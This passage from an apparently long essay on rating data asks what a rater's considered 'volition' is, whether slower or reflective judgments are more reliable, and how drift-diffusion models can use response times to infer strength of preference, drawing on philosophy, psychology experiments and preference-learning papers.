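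An outsider who tries to decide which of someone's conflicting desires reflects his true self will probably fall back on her own values. *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (Knobe, 2024) starts with Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self, as Frankfurt's theory would suggest. Knobe contrasts her case with a reversed one to support the conclusion in his title. In an earlier experiment by Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), participants read about a man who believed that homosexuality was wrong but was attracted to men. Liberals were more inclined than conservatives to see the attraction as part of his true self, though both groups had the same information about what he wanted and what he wished he wanted. The experiment was about true selves rather than ratings, but an engineer who has to guess which of a rater's conflicting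 desires is the real one is in much the same position as those participants.

In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call a preference about preferences a "meta-preference". They argue that the usual standards for an idealised judgment, such as calm reflection, full information and plenty of time, are also meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and Franklin and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which emotional decisions were more consistent than unemotional ones. They add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. For example, a man who loves cat videos but is slightly embarrassed by them would keep his cat videos, even if he would prefer not to like them.

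### Ideal advisers

Economists and philosophers had already been working on the same problem without using the word "volition". In 1977, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which her behaviour shows, from her true ones. Manifest preferences include any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi excluded some true preferences from the total that society should promote, namely those based on envy, malice or sadism, however well informed they were. He would therefore have ignored the video maker's low mark for his rival, even if the video maker had been proud of his envy.

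The philosopher Richard Brandt turned the idea into a procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). A person brings the relevant facts to mind, vividly and repeatedly, when they could affect what she wants. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it survives this and irrational if it fades. The ashamed man would remind himself, each time he felt the shame, that the videos hurt nobody and that he enjoys them. If the shame faded, a platform could disregard it. But a shame that goes back to early childhood might not respond to facts, however often he repeated them, and by Brandt's definition it would then be rational.

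Peter Railton (1986) added a second person to the account. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse, while clear fluids would help. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with complete knowledge of his body and circumstances. For Railton, what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want. This combines full information with a preference about preferences, and is close to Hoang's idea that a well-informed rater would prefer to prefer the mathematics.

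It matters that Lonnie-Plus gives advice rather than simply setting an example. Michael Smith, who defended a related view in *The Moral Problem* (1994), later explained why with a case borrowed from Watson. A squash player has just suffered a humiliating defeat and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A perfectly rational player would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player tries this, he may well hit his opponent, so a perfectly rational adviser would tell him to leave the court. The same distinction between example and advice applies to ratings. If our rater knew everything about prime numbers, she would find an introductory proof tedious and never choose to watch it. But she might rank it first if she were advising her actual self or millions of beginners.

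Smith expected that fully rational people would end up wanting the same things for anyone in the same circumstances. If he was right, volitions would be much less varied than votes, and a platform could in principle learn one person's volition from another's. Hoang assumes the opposite, writing that human preferences may never converge. Nobody has observed fully rational people, so the disagreement is unlikely to end soon. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm nevertheless recommended theories of this general kind as a starting point for machine ethics.

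### Is there one fully informed viewpoint?

In 1994 David Sobel argued that the adviser may not exist. To judge which of two lives is better for her, the adviser has to know what each is like, and for many lives a description is not enough. If she lives through them one after the other, what she learns in the first changes how she experiences the second, so she never finds out what the second is like for someone who has known nothing else. If she instead forgets each life before the next one starts and recovers all the memories at the end, she has to weigh, all at once, experiences she had as very different people, and there may be no single correct way to do so. Different orders or ways of recovering the memories might lead her to different verdicts.

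Comparing two videos is much easier than comparing whole lives. A rater can watch both in half an hour, and most of what she needs to know is a few facts about their accuracy and likely effects. But Sobel's argument still applies to some of Tournesol's criteria, including "layman-friendly". Someone who has understood a proof can no longer experience it as a beginner would, so having more information makes her a worse judge, or at least forces her to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether beginners can answer questions about the proof afterwards.

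### An economist inside the person?

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raised a different objection in 2016. They criticised economists who accept that people make mistakes and then try to recover the preferences people would have revealed if they had made none. In their view, this treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They found no support in psychology for the assumption that such an agent exists, with complete and consistent preferences.

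In a well-known example, cafeteria customers take whatever is at the front of the display. One customer takes the cake when the cake is in front and the fruit when the fruit is. We might try to find out which she really prefers by imagining her with perfect information, unlimited attention and complete self-control. She would then know how many calories are in the cake and how the display affects her, but none of this would tell her how much she wants cake. If cake simply looks more appealing to her at the front, she makes no error of reasoning by choosing it, so her choice may still change with the display.

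The objection is strong if a volition is defined as a ranking stored in the rater's head, but weaker if it is defined as what the rater would answer under stated conditions, since people do give answers under such conditions and researchers can check how stable they are. A drawback of the second definition is that some pairs of videos will have no stable answer. The kidney comparisons on which Boerstler and colleagues' participants kept reversing themselves may be examples of such pairs. If an algorithm outputs a definite volition for a pair like that, the rater probably doesn't have one.

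### Preferences made while answering

Many psychologists now think that people often construct even ordinary preferences when asked. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) surveys the evidence. People like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. Their preferences also depend on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared a bet with a very good chance of a small prize to one with a modest chance of a large prize. They found that many people choose the safer bet but demand a higher price for the riskier one, which makes it hard to say which bet they prefer.

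Kanwal and Tran describe research in which people who have chosen something come to value it more and the rejected option less, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. If a site asks a rater to think again about a close comparison, her second answer may therefore partly result from her first. She might defend the cat video more firmly because she has already voted for it.

Some answers are less arbitrary than others. Kanwal and Tran distinguish layers of preference: passing wants, practical goals, a person's idea of who she is, and general values such as security or benevolence, which tend to last. A rater may have no stored opinion about this cat and this proof, but she can construct one from fairly stable views about what a website should show to strangers. Researchers can also test how much her answer depends on the question. They can swap the two sides of the screen,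 ask for marks instead of a comparison, or describe the videos differently. If the proof comes out ahead every time, the exact wording can hardly be the reason. If the order flips with the wording, as it does with the bets, the rater has no volition about that pair independent of how the site asks.

### A definition for rating data

These arguments leave room for a modest definition. *A rater's volition about two items is the answer she would give to a stated question, and would readily endorse as her own, if she had examined both items, knew the facts that matter to the question and had time to think.*

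The definition takes full information from Harsanyi and Railton, but limits it to facts that matter to one question. It allows the rater time to think but sets no minimum, so an expert who needs only two seconds can answer in two seconds. The requirement that she would endorse the answer comes from Frankfurt, and it rules out the low mark that the envious video maker gives his rival and wishes he had not given. The word "readily" keeps the volition at what Yudkowsky calls a short distance, which excludes the judgments of a future self whom the rater would not recognise. Whether anyone may act on the volition when the rater voted otherwise is a separate question. The ashamed man remains a borderline case. His volition favors the cat video if he would drop his shame after a frank talk with a friend, but is against it if he would keep his shame and stand by it.

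A volition is a probability distribution p(r | C), where r is the slider position, from −1 to 1, and C is the set of conditions in the definition, which the platform has to spell out. An average alone would not distinguish a rater who thinks the two videos are equally good from one who has no settled view. After reflection, the first rater would leave the slider in the middle every time, while the second would move it 0.8 towards the mathematics video half the time and 0.8 towards the cat video the other half. Both have an average answer of 0, but the variance is 0 for the first rater and 0.64 for the second. If the distribution also changes with the wording of the question, C has to include the wording.

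A platform cannot observe p(r | C) directly. It can observe a considered judgment by giving the rater the facts and time to think, and recording her answer. That answer is usually better evidence of her volition than a quick click, but she may still be envious, tired or missing a fact that the platform did not know either.

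## Are slower judgments more reliable?

A platform that asks raters to slow down will collect fewer answers, because some people will give up and others will compare fewer videos. It therefore needs some reason to think that the answers it still gets are better. It could check answers to an arithmetic question against the solution, but there is no answer key for whether a video of a proof about prime numbers deserves more viewers than one of a cat in a bathtub. There are still at least five ways to test how far to rely on such a judgment.

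### Five tests

One test is stability, which the kidney studies measured by repeating comparisons. If a rater picks the documentary over the clickbait with probability p each time, her two answers agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

The careful raters in the earlier example would repeat their judgments 82% of the time and the hasty ones 68%. However, a high repeat rate doesn't rule out a consistent bias.

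A platform can also check whether a rater's judgments are consistent with each other. If she ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, her judgments form a cycle. Random answers to these three comparisons would form a cycle 25% of the time (two of the eight possible patterns), so a rater whose rate is far lower is probably not guessing. But she may still be using a poor criterion consistently, such as always picking the brighter thumbnail.

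A third test is whether the judgment holds up under new information. The platform gives the rater a relevant fact, such as that the documentary misquotes its main source, and asks her again. If she changes her answer, the first one depended on not knowing the fact. If she keeps it, she may have had good reasons or may just be stubborn.

The platform can also wait a few days, show the rater her earlier answers and ask which one she stands by. This test comes closest to the definition of a volition.

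Some judgments are true or false. A documentary either misquotes its source or doesn't, so a platform can check some ratings for "reliable and not misleading" against the facts. It can't check ratings for "entertaining and relaxing" this way.

### Fast and slow thinking

The belief that slow judgments are better often rests on dual-process theory, which Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made famous. The theory distinguishes intuition, or System 1, which is quick and effortless, from deliberation, or System 2, which is slow and uses working memory. In its most influential version, a person first gets an intuitive answer and sometimes corrects it by deliberating.

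*Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) illustrates this with two trays of marbles. The small tray has one red marble out of ten, and the large one has nine out of a hundred. You win a prize if you draw a red marble. Many people choose the large tray because it has more red marbles, although it gives them a 9% chance of winning instead of 10%. According to the theory, comparing the proportions takes deliberation, and most people avoid the effort.

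Joshua Greene and others extended the theory to moral dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. On their account, people intuitively refuse to kill and need to deliberate before accepting the sacrifice. Theorists of cooperation disagree about whether people are selfish by instinct and generous on reflection, or the reverse.

None of these theorists claims that deliberation always gives the right answer. In *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* (2020), De Neys warns against inferring that a moral judgment is correct because people reach it by deliberating. Researchers can check a deliberate answer to a logic puzzle against the solution, but they have no such solution for a moral dilemma, so treating the deliberate judgment as correct would assume what they need to show.

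In his 2023 paper, he disputes a more basic assumption, that intuition can't produce some answers, and argues that the evidence doesn't support it for logic, morals or cooperation. In his reply, *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene accepts that these moral dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one. He still thinks they involve two processes, one emotional and one rational, and relies mainly on studies of people with brain lesions. Sherman and Klein (2023), in *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic*, go further and deny that the two-system picture describes behaviour accurately.

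Quick answers can also err in a predictable direction without a second system of thinking. *"Bayesian anchoring" and the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes* (Fumarola, Kusmierz and Dekker, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 512 among those who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and 2,250 among those who saw the same numbers in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards by too little.

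Fumarola and colleagues model such judgments as a first guess that a person revises as she considers more evidence. In a simplified version, where she trusts her first guess as much as one piece of evidence, her estimate after n pieces is

estimate = (first guess + n × average of the evidence) / (n + 1)

After a rater considers one piece of evidence, half of the error in her first guess remains, and after nine, a tenth remains. This assumes that the evidence is right on average. If everything she knows about vaccines comes from the video she is judging, thinking longer will bring her closer to whatever the video claims.

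### Answering twice

Fast and slow answers may come from different people, so comparing them does not show whether anyone changed their mind. In a two-response experiment, each person answers immediately and then again after thinking. *Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) reports four such experiments with about 100 people each. In one type of problem, a crowd contains 995 IT technicians and 5 boxers, and participants have to say whether a member described as "strong" is more likely to be a technician or a boxer. The numbers favour a technician, but the stereotype favours a boxer. The other problems were syllogisms with misleading conclusions, such as "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Roses are flowers", where the conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises.

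To keep participants from deliberating over their first answer, two of the experiments gave them only three seconds to respond, and two made them memorise a pattern of dots at the same time. The results hardly differed between experiments, and the table gives the averages.

| First answer, then final answer | Technician or boxer | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
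| Wrong, right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

Most people who ended up with the right answer had given it at the start (75% of correct final answers on the problems about technicians and boxers, and 88% on syllogisms). Further thought helped a little. On the problems about technicians and boxers, it corrected 15% of the wrong answers and changed 10% of the right ones to wrong ones, which raised accuracy from 33% to 40%.

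Suppose extra time had the same effect on the seventy hasty raters who compared clickbait with a documentary, 56 of whom voted for the clickbait and 14 for the documentary. About eight or nine of the 56 would switch, and one or two of the 14 would switch the other way. With the three clickbait votes from the careful raters, the clickbait would still win by 52 to 48. This is only an illustration, since judging videos is different from solving logic puzzles, but it suggests that a short pause may not be enough to remove a strong shared bias.

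The participants were also very confident in the answers they kept, including the wrong ones, and most showed the same pattern on nearly every problem. A test of stability would therefore not have caught their mistakes.

Participants in the first experiment may have had time to think but no reason to use it, since it paid 30 cents. In 2023, Benjamin Enke and colleagues tested the effect of motivation on 1,236 students in Nairobi, using several well-known reasoning problems, including one on base rates. Some students could earn more than a month's income for correct answers. They took 40% longer than the others but did only slightly better or no better. Raters who try harder may spend longer on the same mistaken approach.

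A second look helped more in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026). Non-experts, usually five per question, answered and then reconsidered with their first answer in front of them but no new facts. Accuracy rose from 83% to 88% on 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions, and from 38% to 40% on 250 questions about the timing of events. Participants also read the text of 908 film reviews and guessed the mark out of ten that went with each. Their typical error (the root mean square) fell from 1.56 points to 1.41.

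Majority voting raised accuracy from 90% to 98% on the mathematics and from 45% to 58% on the questions about time. Small individual gains can make a crowd much more accurate if people's remaining mistakes differ. Some of the improvement may come from practice, because the second attempt always follows the first. But a second look can also help when people learn nothing new, because they may not use what they know at first. When Tao and colleagues gave five language models the same second look, none improved consistently, and all five got worse at the film marks.

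There is no correct answer to how generous someone should be. In *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*, Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys (2021) asked 112 students to choose between a nearly equal and a more selfish split of 100 points, worth about a dollar, with a stranger. The students first answered under a four-second limit and a memory task, then gave a final answer with no time limit. About 16% of the answers changed, but the changes nearly cancelled out, so the share of selfish choices only went from 51.6% to 50.4%.

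The extra time would have made almost no difference to a crowd's score, even though about one answer in six changed. The results were similar in two other games, one about punishing unfair offers and the other about contributing to a common fund.

The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports. Bago and colleagues gave a separate group of students the same game without a time limit. These students answered in 2.5 seconds on average, only half a second longer than the students under time pressure, so most of them can hardly have deliberated. The researchers therefore repeated the game with a compulsory ten-second wait before the final answer. Even then, only 12% of the final selfish choices and 20% of the final generous ones were reversals of the first answer. But a compulsory wait does not ensure that people deliberate, and they might think harder with more than a few cents at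 stake.

In *The intuitive greater good* (2019), Bago and De Neys report that across four studies of moral dilemmas, most people who finally chose to sacrifice one person to save several had made that choice at the start.

### Deadlines and the people who miss them

Many more studies set a time limit for some participants and make others wait. In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people gave more to a common fund when they had to decide within ten seconds. In 2017 Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues published the results of 21 new runs of one of the experiments, which they had coordinated in different laboratories. In the new runs, people under time pressure gave 0.37 percentage points less than people who had to wait, whereas in the original data they gave 8.6 points more.

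The new laboratories could have found an effect by dropping everyone who broke the time limits, as the original analysis did. In their data, this made people under pressure appear to give 10.4 points more. But two thirds of the people under pressure had missed the deadline, and those who met it probably differed from the rest. Perhaps they understood the game quickly or already felt like cooperating. A platform that compares its fast answers with its slow ones risks the same error, because its raters decide for themselves how long to take. Two-response experiments are less prone to this error because they compare each person's own two answers.

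According to De Neys, Rand's 2019 survey of the field found that limiting deliberation increased cooperative choices by 3.1% on average. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) found that neither time pressure nor a memory task changed how more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States responded to moral dilemmas or gave to charity.

What people do with the time may matter more than how long they take. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports on a study in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. Greene's original theory would predict the opposite, because it links deliberation to weighing consequences.

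### When reasons make things worse

In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked 49 students to taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts at *Consumer Reports* had already ranked. Before rating the jams, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the others wrote about an unrelated topic. The second group's ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for those who gave reasons. In a second study, students who analysed their reasons were less likely to choose the university courses that earlier students had rated highly.

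Wilson and Schooler suggest that people write down the reasons that are easiest to put into words, then adjust their opinion to match. Someone may like a jam for its overall taste but find it easier to write about the lumps. The sample was small, and students may reasonably like different jams from experts. A 1993 follow-up by Wilson and colleagues used a better standard, the person's own later opinion. Students chose a poster to take home, and 36% of those who had given reasons took a humorous poster rather than an art print, compared with 5% of the others. When the researchers phoned a few weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their choice.

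There is little good evidence that people choose better when they don't think. In 2006 Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues claimed that they do when the choice is complicated. Their participants read a dozen facts about each of four cars. Those who then solved puzzles for four minutes picked the best car more often than those who spent the time thinking about the cars. Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated the comparison with 399 people in 2015 and found no advantage for distraction. They also reviewed the earlier experiments and found that the apparent advantage came from small, unreliable ones.

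People can also sincerely give reasons for a choice they didn't make, an effect called choice blindness. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs and picked the more attractive face. In some rounds the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. They noticed the swap immediately about 13% of the time. When they didn't notice, many explained the choice without hesitation, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

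The effect extends beyond faces to moral opinions. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a questionnaire on moral issues and secretly reversed the wording of two statements after they answered. When the researchers went through the answers with them, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of what they had first said.

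These experiments suggest that a rater's written explanation may not show that she considered her answer, since a rater who hit the wrong end of the slider could write a good defence of the result. They also show a problem with asking people later whether they stand by an answer, because they may endorse whatever the website says they chose.

### Coming back two days later

Chatbots usually collect ratings right after answering, before the user has tried the recipe or checked the advice. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asked for a second rating when a related email suggested the user might have acted on the answer. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave both ratings for 71 conversations, on average 44 hours apart.

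The second ratings were mostly lower. Participants lowered their rating for trust 32 times and raised it 8 times, and they lowered their rating for clarity 29 times and never raised it. The drop in trust was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it was the only significant result among the five qualities tested, so it could easily be chance. The drop in clarity was not significant (p = 0.068) even though every change was downward, probably because the test counted people rather than conversations. That would be the right way to count, because one disappointed user can supply many of the changes.

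Gebreegziabher and colleagues attribute the changes in ratings to participants seeing results and checking answers, rather than to the passage of time alone. In the interviews, one participant said she had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described to her, until one of them explained that it no longer applied. Another followed a recipe and found parts of it confusing. A third raised his rating and credited the extra time to reflect, but he had also read several scientific papers in the meantime. The study had no group that waited two days without learning anything, so it cannot show how much effect time has by itself.

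People also trust judgments more simply because they are slow. In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (De Neys and Raoelison, 2025), participants, about 240 in most studies, rated people described as reflective as better reasoners than people described as intuitive, even when the descriptions gave both the same accuracy. They also did so under time pressure. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, a 2026 experiment with chatbots, found that answers seemed more thoughtful when they arrived after 9 to 20 seconds than after 2. A platform that asks a rater to choose between her quick answer and her slow one should therefore not tell her which is which.

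### Which questions need more time?

Extra time helps most when a rater already has what she needs but hasn't used it. For example, to judge whether a video is "reliable and not misleading", she might have to notice that its conclusion doesn't follow from its own figures. This is much like the mathematics questions that people got right on a second look. If the video misquotes someone, extra time helps only if she uses it to look up the original source.

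For questions that weigh one value against another, such as whether the site should widely recommend a video, the experiments on generosity and moral dilemmas suggest that a longer pause will change some individual answers but barely move the average. A platform that wants an accurate average would probably gain more from recruiting a wider range of raters than from making raters wait longer. A platform that wants to know a particular rater's volition has more reason to ask her twice, although she may change her answer only because she finds the two videos she is comparing about equally good.

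Judging whether something is "entertaining and relaxing" is closer to judging the jams and the posters. Asking for reasons may do harm, because the rater could talk herself into an opinion that she later drops. The platform could let her answer quickly, then ask again some weeks later without showing her the first answer.

Nobody has yet tested these predictions on ratings of videos. A platform could do so by randomly assigning raters a minimum time of five seconds or two minutes, with or without a short fact sheet, and with or without a bonus for careful work. Comparing the eight groups would separate the effects of time, information and motivation, as long as the analysis kept the raters who ignored the instructions. A second round some weeks later could test which answers the raters still endorsed. Owain Evans and co-authors have already collected quick and slow answers from the same people,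 though their aim was to train algorithms to predict the slow ones.

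## What does the time taken to answer reveal?

When a rater picks the cat video over the mathematics video, the platform learns which one she prefers but not how strongly. Without knowing how strongly, it cannot predict how likely she is to make the same choice again, as *Revealed strength of preference* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019) points out. Her response time may help, and a website can record it without asking her anything more, as Tournesol already does. But a two-second answer may mean either that she found the choice obvious or that she didn't bother to think. The platform would want to give her answer more weight in the first case and less in the second.

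### The drift-diffusion model

Most attempts to interpret response times use the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. In this model, a rater accumulates noisy evidence until she has enough to decide. The evidence starts at zero, rises when something favours the cat and falls when something favours the mathematics. It rises on average by v per unit of time, and this number, the drift, represents the strength of her preference. Random noise is added to the drift, with a standard deviation of 1 after one unit of time. She picks the cat when the evidence reaches a threshold at +a, and the mathematics when it reaches −a. A careful rater has a high threshold, so she needs a lot of evidence before she answers.

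If v is positive, the cat is the better answer by her own lights, and she gives it with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a score difference of 2av. A platform that infers this difference from answers alone therefore can't separate the strength of the preference from the rater's carefulness.

The average time follows from a short argument. The evidence grows by v per unit of time, so when she stops it stands, on average, at v times the average time. But at that moment it is also at either +a or −a. If we code her answer as +1 for the cat and −1 for the mathematics, the evidence must average a times her mean answer, which is tanh(av). Setting the two equal gives

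mean time = (a / v) · tanh(av)

mean answer / mean time = v / a

(With no preference, the mean time is a².) The second formula makes response times attractive because, if everyone has the same threshold, dividing the mean answer by the mean time gives the strength of the preference.

More careful raters take longer. With a drift of v = 1, a rater with a threshold of 0.5 picks the cat 73% of the time and takes 0.23 units on average. With a threshold of 1, she picks it 88% of the time and takes 0.76 units, and with a threshold of 2, 98% of the time and 1.93 units. But more care only helps if the evidence favours the option she would choose on reflection. Suppose her evidence comes from the thumbnails, so that her drift is 1 towards a clickbait video she would reject on reflection. Raising her threshold from 0.5 to 2 then makes her pick the clickbait 98% of the time instead of 73%.

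### Two raters at the same speed

The table compares a rater who has a strong preference for the cat with one who has a mild preference and little patience.

| | Sure rater | Careless rater |
|---|---|---|
| Drift v | 4 | 1 |
| Threshold a | 1 | 0.5 |
| Picks the cat | 99.97% | 73% |
| Mean time | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Mean answer / mean time | 4 | 2 |

If one unit of time is ten seconds, the sure rater takes 2.5 seconds on average and the careless one 2.3. The times for single answers vary far more than this difference, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.9 seconds, so a platform would need over 500 answers from each rater to tell the two averages apart. The ratio gives drifts of 4 and 2, when the true ones are 4 and 1, so half of the careless rater's estimated drift comes from her carelessness. If her threshold were 0.25, she would pick the cat only 62% of the time, but the ratio would give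 her a drift of 4, the same as the sure rater's.

Recorded times also include time spent looking at the screen and moving the slider. If this adds 2.5 seconds to every answer and the platform doesn't subtract it, the two ratios fall to about 2 and 1.

### How people read a pause

People routinely infer each other's preferences from how long they take to choose. A friend who says "movie" at once when offered a movie or a hike, but hesitates between a movie and a museum, probably likes museums more than hiking. In *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021) compared such inferences with those of a drift-diffusion model run in reverse, which infers the preference from the choice and the time it took. In the first experiment, 415 participants watched videos of someone choosing between two bowls after three, five, seven or nine seconds,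 and judged how strongly that person preferred the chosen item. On a scale from 0 to 50, their estimates fell by nearly three points per second, from about 36 at three seconds to 19 at nine. One participant in ten ignored the time and always reported the strongest possible preference.

In a second experiment, the person in the video chose A over B in three seconds and A over C in nine. The choices alone don't show whether the person prefers B or C, but participants could use the times to predict that the person would pick C over B.

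Gates and colleagues then told participants that the person was feeling cautious or careless. Participants drew weaker conclusions from a careless person's response times, as the model predicts if they imagine that person having a lower threshold. They could make this adjustment only because they knew the person was careless, and a platform that has only an answer and a time lacks that information.

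### Speed and intuition

Under the idea of fast and slow thinking, a quick answer could also mean that the rater followed her intuition. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, argue that speed alone cannot show this. They imagine two experimenters who want to know whether people intuitively favour ale or bourbon. The first offers excellent ales and cheap bourbons, so the ale choices are mostly easy and therefore fast. The second does the opposite and finds that bourbon is the fast choice. Each experimenter would mistake an effect of the drinks on offer for an intuitive preference.

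Krajbich and colleagues saw the same thing in their data. Twenty-five people each made 70 choices between a selfish and a generous way of dividing money with someone else. They took 2.8 seconds over selfish choices and 3.1 over generous ones, but this doesn't show that people are selfish by instinct, because the options on offer led participants to choose selfishly 64% of the time. People who mostly chose generously were slower when they chose selfishly, and people who chose each about half the time showed almost no difference. Once the researchers took into account how much better each person found one option than the other, selfish and generous choices took equally long.

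The researchers could also deliberately produce a difference in response times. In an experiment on money now or later, 41 people chose the immediate $25 in 53% of cases, and immediate and delayed choices took about the same time. When the researchers kept only the trials in which the immediate payment was fairly attractive, immediate choices were significantly faster. They then repeated Rand, Greene and Nowak's common-fund game, in which fast players had given more, and varied how much each contribution paid back. Depending on that return, the original pattern appeared, disappeared or reversed.

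The results mean that platforms cannot assume faster votes are less considered. If a site keeps pairing delightful cats with dull lectures, votes for cats will be faster than votes for lectures, even if every rater thinks carefully. The results do not refute the idea of two kinds of thinking, which *Rethinking fast and slow* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues, 2016), a commentary on the paper, defines without mentioning speed. They also leave open whether time pressure changes what people do.

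### A running count

Economists have used response times to deal with a different problem, which is that a rater who picks the cat 60% of the time does not necessarily prefer it on average. Suppose her tastes vary with her mood. In 60 moods out of 100 she likes the cat better by 1 point, and in the other 40 she likes the mathematics better by 3 points. On average she prefers the mathematics by 0.6 points. Most statistical models exclude such cases by assuming that the noise is symmetric, which nobody can check from choices alone.

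Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, show that times can replace this assumption. If strong preferences produce quick answers, the 40 votes for the mathematics in the example will come faster than the 60 for the cat. We can line up her answers from the quickest to the slowest and keep a running count. If the cat is never behind at any point, she prefers the cat on average, or at least does not prefer the mathematics, whatever shape the noise has. In symbols, with p the share of choices for x, and F(x)(t) and F(y)(t) the shares of the choices for x and for y that she has made by time t, the condition is

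F(y)(t) ≤ p / (1 − p) · F(x)(t) for all t

In the example, the mathematics gets 40 votes before the cat gets any, so the test does not identify the cat as the favourite.

Response times can also help rank two options that nobody has compared, if the noise is symmetric. Suppose a lecture beats both the cat and the documentary 75% of the time, so the votes alone don't show which of the two should rank higher. If the lecture leads the cat by d on average, symmetry means that the lead exceeds 2d as often as it drops below zero, which is 25% of the time. Because larger leads produce quicker answers, these are the quickest third of the votes for the lecture, and the slowest of them corresponds to a lead of exactly 2d. If the quickest third takes up to four seconds against the cat and up to nine against the documentary, the documentary is closer to the lecture and so ranks above the cat. Average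 times would not work, because the right percentile depends on how often the lecture wins. *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021), the version published three years later, reports remarkably accurate predictions with these tools. *Who Likes It More?* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) adapts the approach to groups of people answering surveys and estimates how far response biases distort the results.

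The running count uses no threshold, but the method still assumes a single rule throughout, that the stronger the preference, the quicker the answer. Extra noise in the times does no harm if it comes from an unrelated source, but haste that goes with a particular opinion does. If the seventy hasty raters in the earlier crowd of 100 answer first, the clickbait leads 56 to 14 when they have finished and 59 to 41 at the end, and it is never behind. The test would certify that the crowd prefers the clickbait, because the method treats hasty votes as strong preferences.

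### Learning scores from answers and times

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, apply the drift-diffusion model to the kind of training developers use for chatbots and image generators. Their model predicts the strength v of a preference from the features of the two items. In the main version, they assume everyone has the same known threshold, a = 1, so v equals the mean answer divided by the mean time.

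The obvious method is to predict the mean time for each pair and divide by it, but any mistake in the predicted time then goes straight into the result. Their loss function avoids most of this. For an answer Y (+1 or −1) given after time T, it is

loss = [Y − (T − m) · v₀ − v · m]²

where m is the predicted mean time, v₀ is a rough first estimate of the strength, perhaps from the answers alone, and v is the estimate that training improves. The middle term corrects for the gap between the actual and the predicted time.

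Suppose the true strength is 2. The mean answer is then 0.964 and the mean time 0.482, but the time model wrongly predicts 0.40. Dividing the mean answer by the predicted time gives an estimate of 2.41. With a first estimate of 1.8, the new loss gives 2.04. The remaining error is the product of the error in the predicted time (0.082) and the error in the first estimate (0.2), divided by the predicted time. Statisticians call this reduced sensitivity to small errors in the earlier estimates Neyman orthogonality.

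Response times help most when preferences are strong. A rater gives the better answer 99.97% of the time at v = 4 and 99.995% of the time at v = 5, so it would take thousands of answers to notice the difference. The mean time drops from 0.25 to 0.20, which is much easier to see. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for scores that are a weighted sum of features, the error variance grows exponentially with the strength of preferences when the method uses answers alone, and only linearly when it also uses times. For a single pair, their formulas imply that a method using answers alone needs almost 190 times as much data as one that also uses times at v = 4, but less than twice as much at v = 1.

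The experiments support the mathematics but provide little evidence about people. Sawarni and colleagues generated data from random scoring rules and neural networks, and then used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about half a million examples of generated images. Even with Pick-a-Pic, a scoring model supplied the preferences, and a drift-diffusion simulation produced both the answers and the response times. The new loss beat the alternatives on data that met its assumptions, and the simulation did not include delays from boredom or interruptions.

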